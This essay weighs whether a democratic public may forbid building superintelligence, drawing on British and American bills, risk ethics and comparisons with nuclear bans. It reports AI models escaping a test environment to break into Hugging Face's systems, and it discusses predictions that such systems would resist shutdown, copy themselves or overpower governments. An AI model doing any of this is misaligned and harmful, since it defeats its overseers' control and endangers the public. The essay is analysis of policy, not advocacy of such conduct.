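# May the public forbid the building of a kind of artificial agent? The case for a popular veto, compared with bans on nuclear weapons

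## What is being proposed, and what a popular veto means

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several leading AI companies say they intend to build one within about a decade, and since 2025 a loose alliance of scientists, campaigners and legislators has asked for laws to stop them. Such laws would be unusual, because governments mostly regulate a technology after people have begun to use it, and mostly by attaching conditions. The alliance wants the electorate, or the legislature it elects, to forbid a kind of machine before anyone builds it. Whether a democratic public may do that is a question in political philosophy. The long effort to ban nuclear weapons is a partial precedent, and some sponsors of the AI bans cite it.

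### The Statement and the two bills

The movement's best-known text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched in October 2025. In a single sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it, including 5,000 through Ekō, an online campaign group that ran the same petition. Published counts differ because people kept signing after the launch. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first signatories, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry.

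If a legislature enacted the Statement as it stands, nobody could lawfully build a superintelligence until both conditions held. Proof of safety would satisfy only one of them, and the public could still refuse for its own reasons. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who also signed, understated this when he said that the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

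Within a year the demand had reached two national legislatures. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator for Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. (MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives 3 September, probably in error, since the law firm Pinsent Masons was still describing the bill as forthcoming after the 8th.) Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, set out the main parts:

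- No person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Development of other advanced AI stops until a new federal regulator is running and has rules and a review process in place.
- The regulator is a cabinet-level department. It monitors the most advanced systems, supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversees the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody has built.
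- Violators face severe penalties, which the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.
- The United States makes it policy to seek similar bans abroad, with export controls among the means.

Some of the people who build these systems support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two of them, a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. According to the article, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

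Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona promptly repeated the call for a permanent ban. Landes reported that month, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, that the Senate bill, S. 5493, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so unless Congress acts very quickly, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027. They would also face a hostile president. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Donald Trump telling the UN General Assembly "We will only encourage superintelligence", although he seems to have used the word as a grander name for AI in general.

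The British bill is slightly older. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Parliament lists the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. The draft that ControlAI circulated in May, titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, may differ in places from the version Sobel presented.

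That draft makes it an offence to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence. It also deals at length with what it calls precursors, which are capabilities, systems or inputs that would help somebody to build one. Ministers could require large suppliers of computing power to keep a register of who uses it and for what. They would have to prescribe precautions against improving a model's skill at hacking or manipulation. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, would be a crime in itself. The draft also aims to make progress towards an international ban.

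More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined, but was open to narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

The second reading, at which MPs debate a bill's principle, was due on 13 November but appears not to have taken place. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which it probably would not have been if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. Such an outcome would not be unusual. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, because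 they lack parliamentary time and government support.

Burnham has since come closer to Sobel's view of the problem than to his solution. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by 10 Downing Street at the end of November, he warns that AI may soon improve itself without human direction and proposes four international guardrails for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. They cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit, but do not include a ban on superintelligence.

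### The Hugging Face incident

Backers of both bills cite the same incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in what it believed was a closed environment. The models got out and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that they also used publicly exposed credentials on other services, and MeriTalk reports that there were four such services. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed intrusions by their own models. Sobel predicted in PoliticsHome that without action this would be the first of many such incidents.

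The episode is indirect evidence for banning superintelligence. Neither bill's backers claim that the models involved were superintelligent, and Anthropic attributed its own cases to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, which stricter testing rules might have prevented. The episode better supports the more modest claim that developers have failed to keep their systems contained despite having every reason to do so.

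### The terms

An artificial agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps without a person approving each one. The models that attacked Hugging Face fit that description, but a chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next one does not.

A popular veto is a decision by an electorate, directly or through its elected legislature, that nobody may build a certain kind of thing. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, attempted a local one in 2026, when it voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence. A veto can only block something, so voters do not have to design an alternative. A petition is not a popular veto, however many people sign it, and neither is a bill still in committee.

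Such a decision can take several legal forms. A prohibition forbids building something and has no expiry date. The American bill's ban on superintelligence is a prohibition, and it is "permanent" only in the sense that Congress would have to pass another law to undo it. A moratorium ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. The Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026) reports that the independent Australian MP Andrew Gee has proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, to last until Parliament has established safeguards and expressly ended the restriction. By this definition, the Statement on Superintelligence also asks for a moratorium, although it uses the word "prohibition".

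Licensing forbids building something until a regulator has approved the particular project. For example, a company that wants to build a nuclear power station needs a permit for that plant on that site. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a proposal close to licensing for AI, under which a British regulator could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a model's deployment.

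Proposals often combine these forms. Sanders and Casar would prohibit superintelligence, impose a moratorium on other advanced AI, and then require federal approval before any advanced system goes into use. The form also determines who makes the final decision. Under licensing, officials decide case by case whether a project may go ahead. Under a prohibition they have no such discretion, and a developer who thinks the danger has passed must persuade the legislature to lift it.

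Both bills name superintelligence, but people have also wanted to forbid two other classes of AI. The first is highly autonomous agents, whether or not they are cleverer than people. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks grow with the control that users hand over. The bills cover one use of such agents, automated AI research. In a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says that his bill would halt the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans".

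The other class is systems that might be conscious. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Unlike the other reasons for a ban, his is that the machine itself might suffer. A public that forbade such systems for this reason would be acting for the sake of beings that the ban kept from existing.

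### Right, wisdom and enforcement

A ban raises three separate questions: whether the public has the right to impose it, whether it is wise, and whether anyone could enforce it. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind people. A legitimate body can still judge badly, and even a sensible law it passes may have no effect.

Bloomington's ordinance shows that the three do not always go together. Dave Rollo, who wrote it, regards superintelligence as an existential risk. He conceded that the city could not currently enforce the ban, but hoped it would prompt other cities to act. The mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced on 19 November 2026 that she would veto it. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports that she, too, acknowledged risks from AI. She objected that the ordinance left open how the city would identify violations, what authority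 it had to regulate them and what enforcement would require. She found the possible need to monitor private digital activity especially troubling because the city had recently strengthened its protections against surveillance.

The two of them disagreed mainly about whether it was wise to pass a law to set an example, and little about the danger or the city's current means of enforcement. The council's right to decide is harder to judge. Its members were unanimous and answerable to voters, but a city may lack the legal power to regulate AI development, and Bloomington's residents are a tiny fraction of the people a superintelligence would affect.

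Parliament has the legal power to pass the British bill, since it can forbid almost anything within the United Kingdom, and it has police and courts to enforce its laws. The government has objected that the bill is not the right approach, which questions the bill's wisdom but doesn't dispute Parliament's right to pass it. However, even if every company in Britain obeyed the ban, that alone would not stop a laboratory in California from building such an agent.

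### Nuclear weapons in outline

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, whose atoms can split in a chain reaction fast enough to explode. Producing it takes specialised industrial plants, and international inspections concentrate on these plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon by then, could keep their arsenals but agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; all four have the bomb, though Israel does not admit it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, forbids all its members to develop,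 produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

A state that signs either treaty as a non-nuclear member promises other states that it will renounce the weapon. A government can also pass a law that forbids its citizens to make the weapon while keeping an arsenal of its own. In the United States, a private person who builds an atomic bomb commits a federal crime, while the government owns thousands of warheads. When Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, the parallel is with this criminal law, not with the treaties. Their summary forbids any "person or entity" to build a superintelligence, but leaves it unclear whether the armed forces count as one. ControlAI's draft explicitly binds the Crown, which in British law means the state itself, so the Ministry of Defence would have no more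 right than a company to build a superintelligence. A later Parliament could still repeal that clause without breaking its word to any other country, unless Britain had signed a treaty in the meantime.

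## The case that a people may forbid such agents

A legislature that bans superintelligence stops people who have so far harmed nobody from doing something lawful, so it owes them a justification. The one that best fits the demand for a popular veto starts from consent:

1. Anyone who imposes a grave risk of death on other people without their consent wrongs them.
2. Anyone who built a superintelligence with today's methods would impose such a risk on everybody.
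3. Nobody can collect the individual consent of millions of people, so the result of a fair collective procedure has to stand in for it.
4. A builder's freedom to do research and to trade does not extend to imposing that risk.
5. Therefore a majority, acting through a fair procedure, may forbid the project.

Experts disagree about the factual question of how dangerous superintelligence would be. The other premises are moral claims, which someone who thinks the danger is small can still accept. The conclusion is only that the public has the right to pass a ban, and doing so could still be a mistake.

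Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to arguing this way. Hardin quotes him as saying of the Statement on Superintelligence, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre wants humanity to close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, and to build trustworthy tools instead. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) attributes to him the view that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition.

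Rost attributes the same view to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are better known for the claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If that claim is right, consent hardly needs discussing, because almost nobody would agree to near-certain death. The premise about consent matters more to people who think the risk is lower and that some of their neighbours might want to accept it.

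ControlAI, which wrote the British bill, relies more on the danger than on the public's consent. Its head, Miotti (2026), urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti also rejects the proposal of several AI companies' chief executives to "pace" development, arguing that a slower route to superintelligence ends in the same place. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* similarly holds that governments have a "right and responsibility" to protect citizens from such risks. These arguments support a ban but don't particularly depend on the public choosing it, since a government with a duty to protect its citizens could act on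 expert advice without asking them.

### The right not to be put at risk

Moral philosophers have mostly written about actions with known outcomes. Murder violates the victim's rights, but it is harder to say what is wrong with an action that will probably kill nobody. Robert Nozick, the American libertarian, asked how unlikely a harm could be before risking it no longer violated anyone's rights, and he saw no principled cut-off. A tradition that counts the theft of a pin as a violation sets no minimum size for harms, so it can hardly set a minimum probability.

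In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others. A prima facie right holds unless something overrides it, so whoever wants to impose a risk has to justify it. Risk analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. Hansson thinks this leaves out who imposes the risk on whom. He notes that it matters morally whether a man who hopes to earn a fortune risks his own life or somebody else's.

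That difference supports the premise about the builder's freedom. Liberal societies give the founders of an AI company wide latitude to risk their own savings and health on it, but that freedom does not entitle them to risk other people's lives.

The premise about collective procedures needs more defence. Requiring everyone's actual consent would give every resident of a town a veto over every driver in it. Hansson predicts "a society of stalemates". Social contract theorists therefore often ask what people *would* agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this helps with risk, because some reasonable people are cautious and others bold, and nobody has shown that they would agree on the same terms.

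A vote is a third possibility, and here the argument goes beyond Hansson, who offers a test of fairness and does not say that majorities may apply it. People who lose a vote have not consented to the result in any ordinary sense. They have had an equal say, which is less. It may be enough when the result is a refusal, because a majority that forbids superintelligence deprives the minority of something that it might have enjoyed. A majority that permits it exposes the minority to a risk of death that the minority has just voted against. So a collective procedure is a better substitute for consent when the answer is no. (Foreigners would bear the same risk and have no vote either way.)

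### What a 1% risk amounts to

Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Others give much lower figures. The table compares 10%, the bottom of Hinton's range, and 1% with two limits from the literature on risk. According to Hansson, most proposals set the level at which a lethal risk becomes a concern at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and few set it above 1 in 10,000.

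| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Compared with a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 10,000 times the limit |
| 1% | 80 million | 1,000 times the limit |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | at the limit |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | a tenth of the limit |

Regulators tolerate somewhat more than this. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which first worked out its limits for nuclear power stations, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. Spread evenly over ten years, the 1% risk from superintelligence would be 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the British limit, and a 10% risk would be a hundred times the limit.

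The figure of 80 million "expected deaths" is an average that matches no possible outcome, since nobody dies in 99 cases out of 100 and everybody dies in the other. Averages are a good guide when the same kind of decision comes up often. If compulsory seat belts lower a region's expected toll from 400 deaths a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. Hansson points out that this reasoning fails for a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, because no run of luckier decisions could make up for it. The same is surely true of extinction by AI.

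Hinton did not base his estimate on past cases either, since there are none. In discussing experts, Hansson imagines that he has checked a revolver and concluded that it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, although a moment earlier he would have said that he knew it was unloaded. When the stakes rise, a small chance of being wrong starts to matter. On this view, a developer who says that superintelligence will be safe needs much more than a sincere belief. According to Stuart Russell, the developers themselves concede "a significant chance to cause human extinction".

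A sceptic might think there is only one chance in a thousand that Hinton's 10% is right, and no danger otherwise. The sceptic's estimate of the risk is then 1 in 10,000, still ten times the looser of Hansson's two limits. However, the same reasoning would rule out almost any project about which one eminent scientist had a frightening theory. The calculation is a reason to demand evidence from both sides, but it falls well short of proving that the risk is grave.

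### Cars and power stations

One objection is that a consent rule would forbid ordinary activities such as driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk without their agreement. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* observes that most people condemn driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running somebody over but accept it when the chance is 1 in a billion, and that it is hard to draw the line between the two using standard moral theories. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, concedes that an unqualified right against such risks would drastically restrict everybody's freedom.

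For any one person, superintelligence may be no more dangerous than traffic, though defenders of the ban might argue that it is far more dangerous. Nearly 40,000 of about 340 million Americans die on the roads in a typical year, a lifetime risk of close to 1%. That is about the same as the lower of the two figures for superintelligence, yet few people think that motorists as a class wrong everybody else.

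Hansson reaches a better answer by testing a series of rules. The simplest would allow a risk whenever the benefits outweigh it, whoever receives them. He objects to this rule with the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would face a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The release would kill ten people on average and the repair 0.9, so the rule requires the manager to send the repairman in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because a benefit to others does not automatically entitle anyone to sacrifice the repairman.

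At the other extreme, a rule could allow a risk only if the person who bears it gains enough from the same act to outweigh it. This would stop all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. Hansson therefore considers the practice of driving instead of the single trip. If everyone may drive, each person accepts a risk from the others and gets the same freedom in return. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, two towns may each live beside a factory that supplies the other.

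Hansson adds a fairness condition because a society could give one class safe work and another dangerous work, and still leave the second class slightly better off than it would be with no society. His final rule allows a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears the risk.

Driving roughly meets this test. So does a power station, if the people who live near it share fairly in what the whole system provides. Superintelligence looks different, because only a few companies can build it and the public cannot expose them to a comparable risk in return. The companies would also collect much of the profit. And people have to survive to benefit from an exchange of risks. When a motorist kills a pedestrian, the rest of the town still has its roads and hospitals, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits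 that were supposed to justify the risk.

Hansson's rule does not settle the matter, though. Suppose that the developers are right that superintelligence would cure most diseases, and that governments would make the cures available to all. Somebody with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 1% or even 10% risk in exchange, while a healthy 20-year-old might not. When people disagree about whether a bargain is to their advantage, somebody has to decide for all of them, and the company that hopes to profit is a poor choice. A vote at least gives the decision to the people who would bear the risk.

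The reply to the objection therefore requires conceding that, if the argument is sound, a public that judged the exchange to be bad could forbid power stations, or even cars. Most publics have preferred to improve the terms of the exchange with speed limits, compulsory insurance and safety inspections. But the argument would not entitle a majority to forbid whatever it disliked, because it applies only to grave risks.

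### A ban can be repealed

The argument so far applies whether or not people could recover from a bad decision. With superintelligence, they might not. A parliament that bans it by mistake can repeal the ban, though some years of benefits will have been lost. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Alex Sobel predicts that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would resist shutdown, improve itself and make copies of itself. If he is right, nobody could reverse the decision to build it. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary writing for the defence think tank RUSI, warns that humanity will get only one opportunity to avoid "engineering our own extinction".

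Simple algebra shows how much this asymmetry matters. Suppose a superintelligence would bring benefits *B* if it were safe and a loss *L* if it were not, and the chance of the loss is *p*. Building it now has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. Suppose also that a delay would reveal whether it was safe, but lose a fraction *c* of the benefits. The public would then build it only if it was safe, so waiting has an expected value of (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*B*. Waiting is therefore better whenever *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*cB*.

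If the delay forfeits 5% of the benefits and the risk is 1%, the public should wait if the loss would be at least five times the benefits. At a risk of 10%, it should wait even if the loss were only half the benefits. Most people would presumably consider everyone's death a loss well above both thresholds, though someone who expected superintelligence to end disease and poverty for good might dispute that it exceeds the first.

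The case for waiting depends on people learning something during the delay. If nobody researches whether such a system is safe, the public will face the same gamble in ten years. The argument therefore supports a moratorium combined with safety research better than it supports a permanent ban. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because repealing the ban would not help a patient who had already died of an illness that a superintelligence could have cured.

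Irreversibility also affects who may decide whether to build superintelligence. People who lose a democratic vote can usually accept the result partly because they may win the next one. If a majority forbids superintelligence, a later majority can repeal the ban. Anyone who builds a superintelligence that nobody can control makes the decision for every later electorate too, and a company could do this without winning a vote.

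### Who would rule

The constitutional argument is that building a superintelligence could amount to a coup. A company that installed a new government would be carrying out a coup even if that government performed better than the old one. Those who hold public power get it from the people and have no authority to hand it to anyone else. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that even a legislature may not transfer the power to make laws, because the people delegated it to that legislature alone. By this reasoning, an AI company has even less right to transfer public power.

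Today's advocates of a ban often warn that AI could take power from governments. The American bill would outlaw, among other things, AI systems that "have the capacity to overthrow human governments", according to a statement from Sanders' office quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Miotti says such systems could overpower governments and undermine the sovereignty of every nation. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, although he hopes the industry can avoid one by changing course.

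A capacity to overthrow governments is not an attempt to do so, and nearly every democracy keeps an army with that capacity. But elected governments set up their armies, pay for them and can dismiss their generals, and soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. The constitutional argument must therefore also claim that people would have no comparable control over a superintelligence. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* makes that claim, describing such systems as agents able to pursue their own objectives with no human control over their actions.

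Rost examines the most favourable case, in which people deliberately give a superintelligence a limited role in government. Rost tests this arrangement against six conditions that political theorists commonly place on authority, and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Better institutional design might fix two of these failures, but Rost sees no such remedy for the other two. Citizens might be unable to follow the reasons for the system's decisions, and they could not effectively contest a ruler far more capable than themselves.

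The point about contesting decisions comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them. A slave with a kindly master is still a slave. By the same reasoning, even a benevolent superintelligence would dominate the people it governed. Superior judgement would not give it the right to rule, although it might have the competence that Robert Dahl, in his critique of guardianship, thought no human rulers could have. Rost takes these standards from democratic theory, so a reader who rejects that theory need not accept the verdict. Rost answers that existing institutions such as central banks get mixed results on the same standards, so not everything fails them.

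Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, had already made a parallel argument about nuclear weapons in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). According to the summary by its publisher, W. W. Norton, she holds that the US Constitution requires both Congress and the citizenry to rigorously test a decision to go to war. A president who can launch nuclear weapons alone bypasses both, and in this respect rules as a monarch. Scarry also argues from the social contract, whose basic purpose is to prevent people from injuring one another. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear Weapons Are Incompatible With the U.S. Constitution and Democracy* (2014) reports her conclusion that the very existence of the arsenals betrays this purpose, and that the greatest danger is the belief that anyone can possess them legitimately.

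Scarry's argument depends on how many people have to cooperate in a war. A conventional war needs soldiers to enlist and fight, and a legislature to keep paying them, so a population that thinks the war wrong has many chances to withhold its help. According to Gregory (2014), in *Scarry thoughts*, she argues that conventional war allows many levels of consent, while nuclear weapons, like torture, allow none. Millions could die without any chance to refuse. Automation could extend this lack of consent to government as a whole, because a ruler that did not depend on human soldiers, officials or workers would have little to fear from their refusal.

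Scarry probably claims too much. The United States has held free elections throughout its eight decades with nuclear weapons, so the weapons can't be "utterly incompatible with governance", as she puts it. They have removed one decision, though a terrible one, from effective democratic control. Business Standard's *Absolute power*, a critical review of the book, calls her argument legally interesting but "highly abstract", and faults her for never investigating why elected leaders still regard their own nuclear weapons as legitimate. The constitutional case against superintelligence is at least as abstract and more speculative, since nuclear weapons exist and an AI able to displace a government does not. If one did exist, though, it would threaten self-government more directly than anything Scarry describes, because a president with sole control of the arsenal still has to leave office after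 losing an election.

Scarry's argument is aimed at a government's own arsenal, and the constitutional argument likewise applies to states as well as companies. A defence ministry that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would usurp the people's authority as surely as a private laboratory would. Locke's principle also implies that permitting such a project requires more authority than forbidding it. An ordinary law is enough to forbid it, because a ban leaves the constitution in place. To permit it, a legislature would need at least the authority required to change the constitution, such as approval in a referendum, and even that might not be enough. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. An electorate that handed power to a ruler it could never remove would be doing much the same.

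## The case that a majority may not, or should not

Mill is better known for limiting what majorities may do. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a society may coerce a member only to prevent harm to others, and that a large majority has no more right to go beyond this than a king has. Many opponents of a ban on superintelligence start from the same principle. If they are right, or if voters are too ignorant to make such decisions, the public may not impose the ban at all. Other opponents accept that the public may decide, but argue that a ban would be a mistake because it would postpone great benefits or concentrate power in governments.

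### Harm and conjecture

Superintelligence does not exist, so it has harmed no one. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that the American bill would punish developers for what their systems could do. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors said in September that today's models can do this, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The Los Angeles Times reports that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, and Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

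Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends a general rule against such laws, which he calls permissionless innovation. The Mercatus Center, where he used to work, explains it as a presumption that people may experiment with new technology unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer says that policy should respond to evidence of concrete potential harm and not to "worst-case hypotheticals". He almost always prefers remedies after the event to controls in advance. Dean Ball, who helped to write Donald Trump's AI Action Plan, put a similar view to the interviewer Robert Wiblin: in a democracy, the people have an impulse and the government reacts to it. (A popular demand for a ban would seem to be just such an impulse.)

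The best evidence for Thierer's rule is how badly governments have judged earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, describe one case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). In the 1990s, the American government feared that encryption would help criminals hide their messages, a harm that was easy to imagine. It restricted exports, proposed a back door that would always let it read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions. Encryption now protects online shopping and banking, but hardly anyone could have listed its benefits in 1995.

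However, both Mill and Thierer allow some action before harm occurs. Mill wrote that a case leaves the province of liberty once there is "a definite risk of damage" to other people. He argued that a government could rightly forbid anyone to make poison if people bought it only to commit murder. Because poisons also have innocent uses, he preferred warning labels and a register of buyers. Thierer would let innovators experiment "unless we can agree that a compelling reason exists" to stop them (*Evasive Entrepreneurs*, 2020, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). Societies usually find out whether they agree by voting. Remedies after the event are also useless if nobody survives to apply them.

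Mill's test supports the American bill's ban on superintelligence more strongly than its ban on precursors. If the sponsors are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, it has no safe use, whereas a program that speeds up AI research has many. Mill might well have required such programs to be registered.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument from liberty, which does not require waiting for harm, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they count the belief that AI could escape control and cause a catastrophe as one of these. They say many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 because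 they thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority, not because they had money at stake.

They also call the danger speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would.

One reply is that this principle applies to both sides. People who would bear the risk can reasonably reject the belief that it is negligible, and by the argument from consent they too are owed a justification. If reasonable people can reject the beliefs behind either policy, the principle doesn't favour either, and a vote may be the fairest way left to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the state coerces a developer when it forbids a project but coerces nobody when it stands aside. That is true, but the developer's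 neighbours may still object to bearing the risk. The asteroid comparison also doesn't suit the case against a ban. Astronomers could keep measuring because nobody could make YR4 arrive sooner, but AI companies choose when to build, and a moratorium would give researchers time to take their measurements.

### Scientific freedom and code as speech

Research has more legal protection than most business activities. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, commits governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. A ban on superintelligence would limit that freedom and might delay those benefits. Britain has ratified the covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so American developers could not rely on it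 in court.

Even where it applies, the covenant lets governments limit these rights by law if the limits are compatible with the nature of the rights and serve only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In 2020, the UN committee that monitors the covenant endorsed precautions against serious and irreversible harm even where scientists are not certain of it. Many countries forbid human reproductive cloning without abolishing biologists' freedom to do research. A parliament would probably violate Article 15 by outlawing all research on machine learning, but probably not by outlawing a single kind of machine after an open debate.

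American developers have a better chance with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish an encryption program. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that his source code, the text that programmers write and read, was protected speech, and that the licensing rules amounted to censorship before publication. If that reasoning applies to programs in general, a law against writing a certain kind of AI looks like a law against writing a certain kind of book.

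The judges said explicitly that they were not holding all software to be expressive. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court protected source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed.

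A ban on building superintelligence would similarly target what a machine does. Training a large model mostly means running calculations in a data centre to produce billions of numbers that no person wrote. Congress could probably forbid that, but it would have much more trouble forbidding researchers to publish papers about how to do it.

### Ignorant voters and divided experts

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that most voters know too little to exercise power over other people. He attributes their ignorance to weak incentives rather than stupidity. One vote among millions almost never changes a result, so somebody who spends a month studying AI policy before voting gains practically no influence. Brennan compares the electorate to a jury. Jurors wrong a defendant if they convict him without attending to the evidence, and the state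 should not enforce their verdict. He thinks everyone has a similar right to have high-stakes political decisions made by competent people. By this standard, a developer facing 20 years in prison could complain that the voters behind the law had never examined the case for it.

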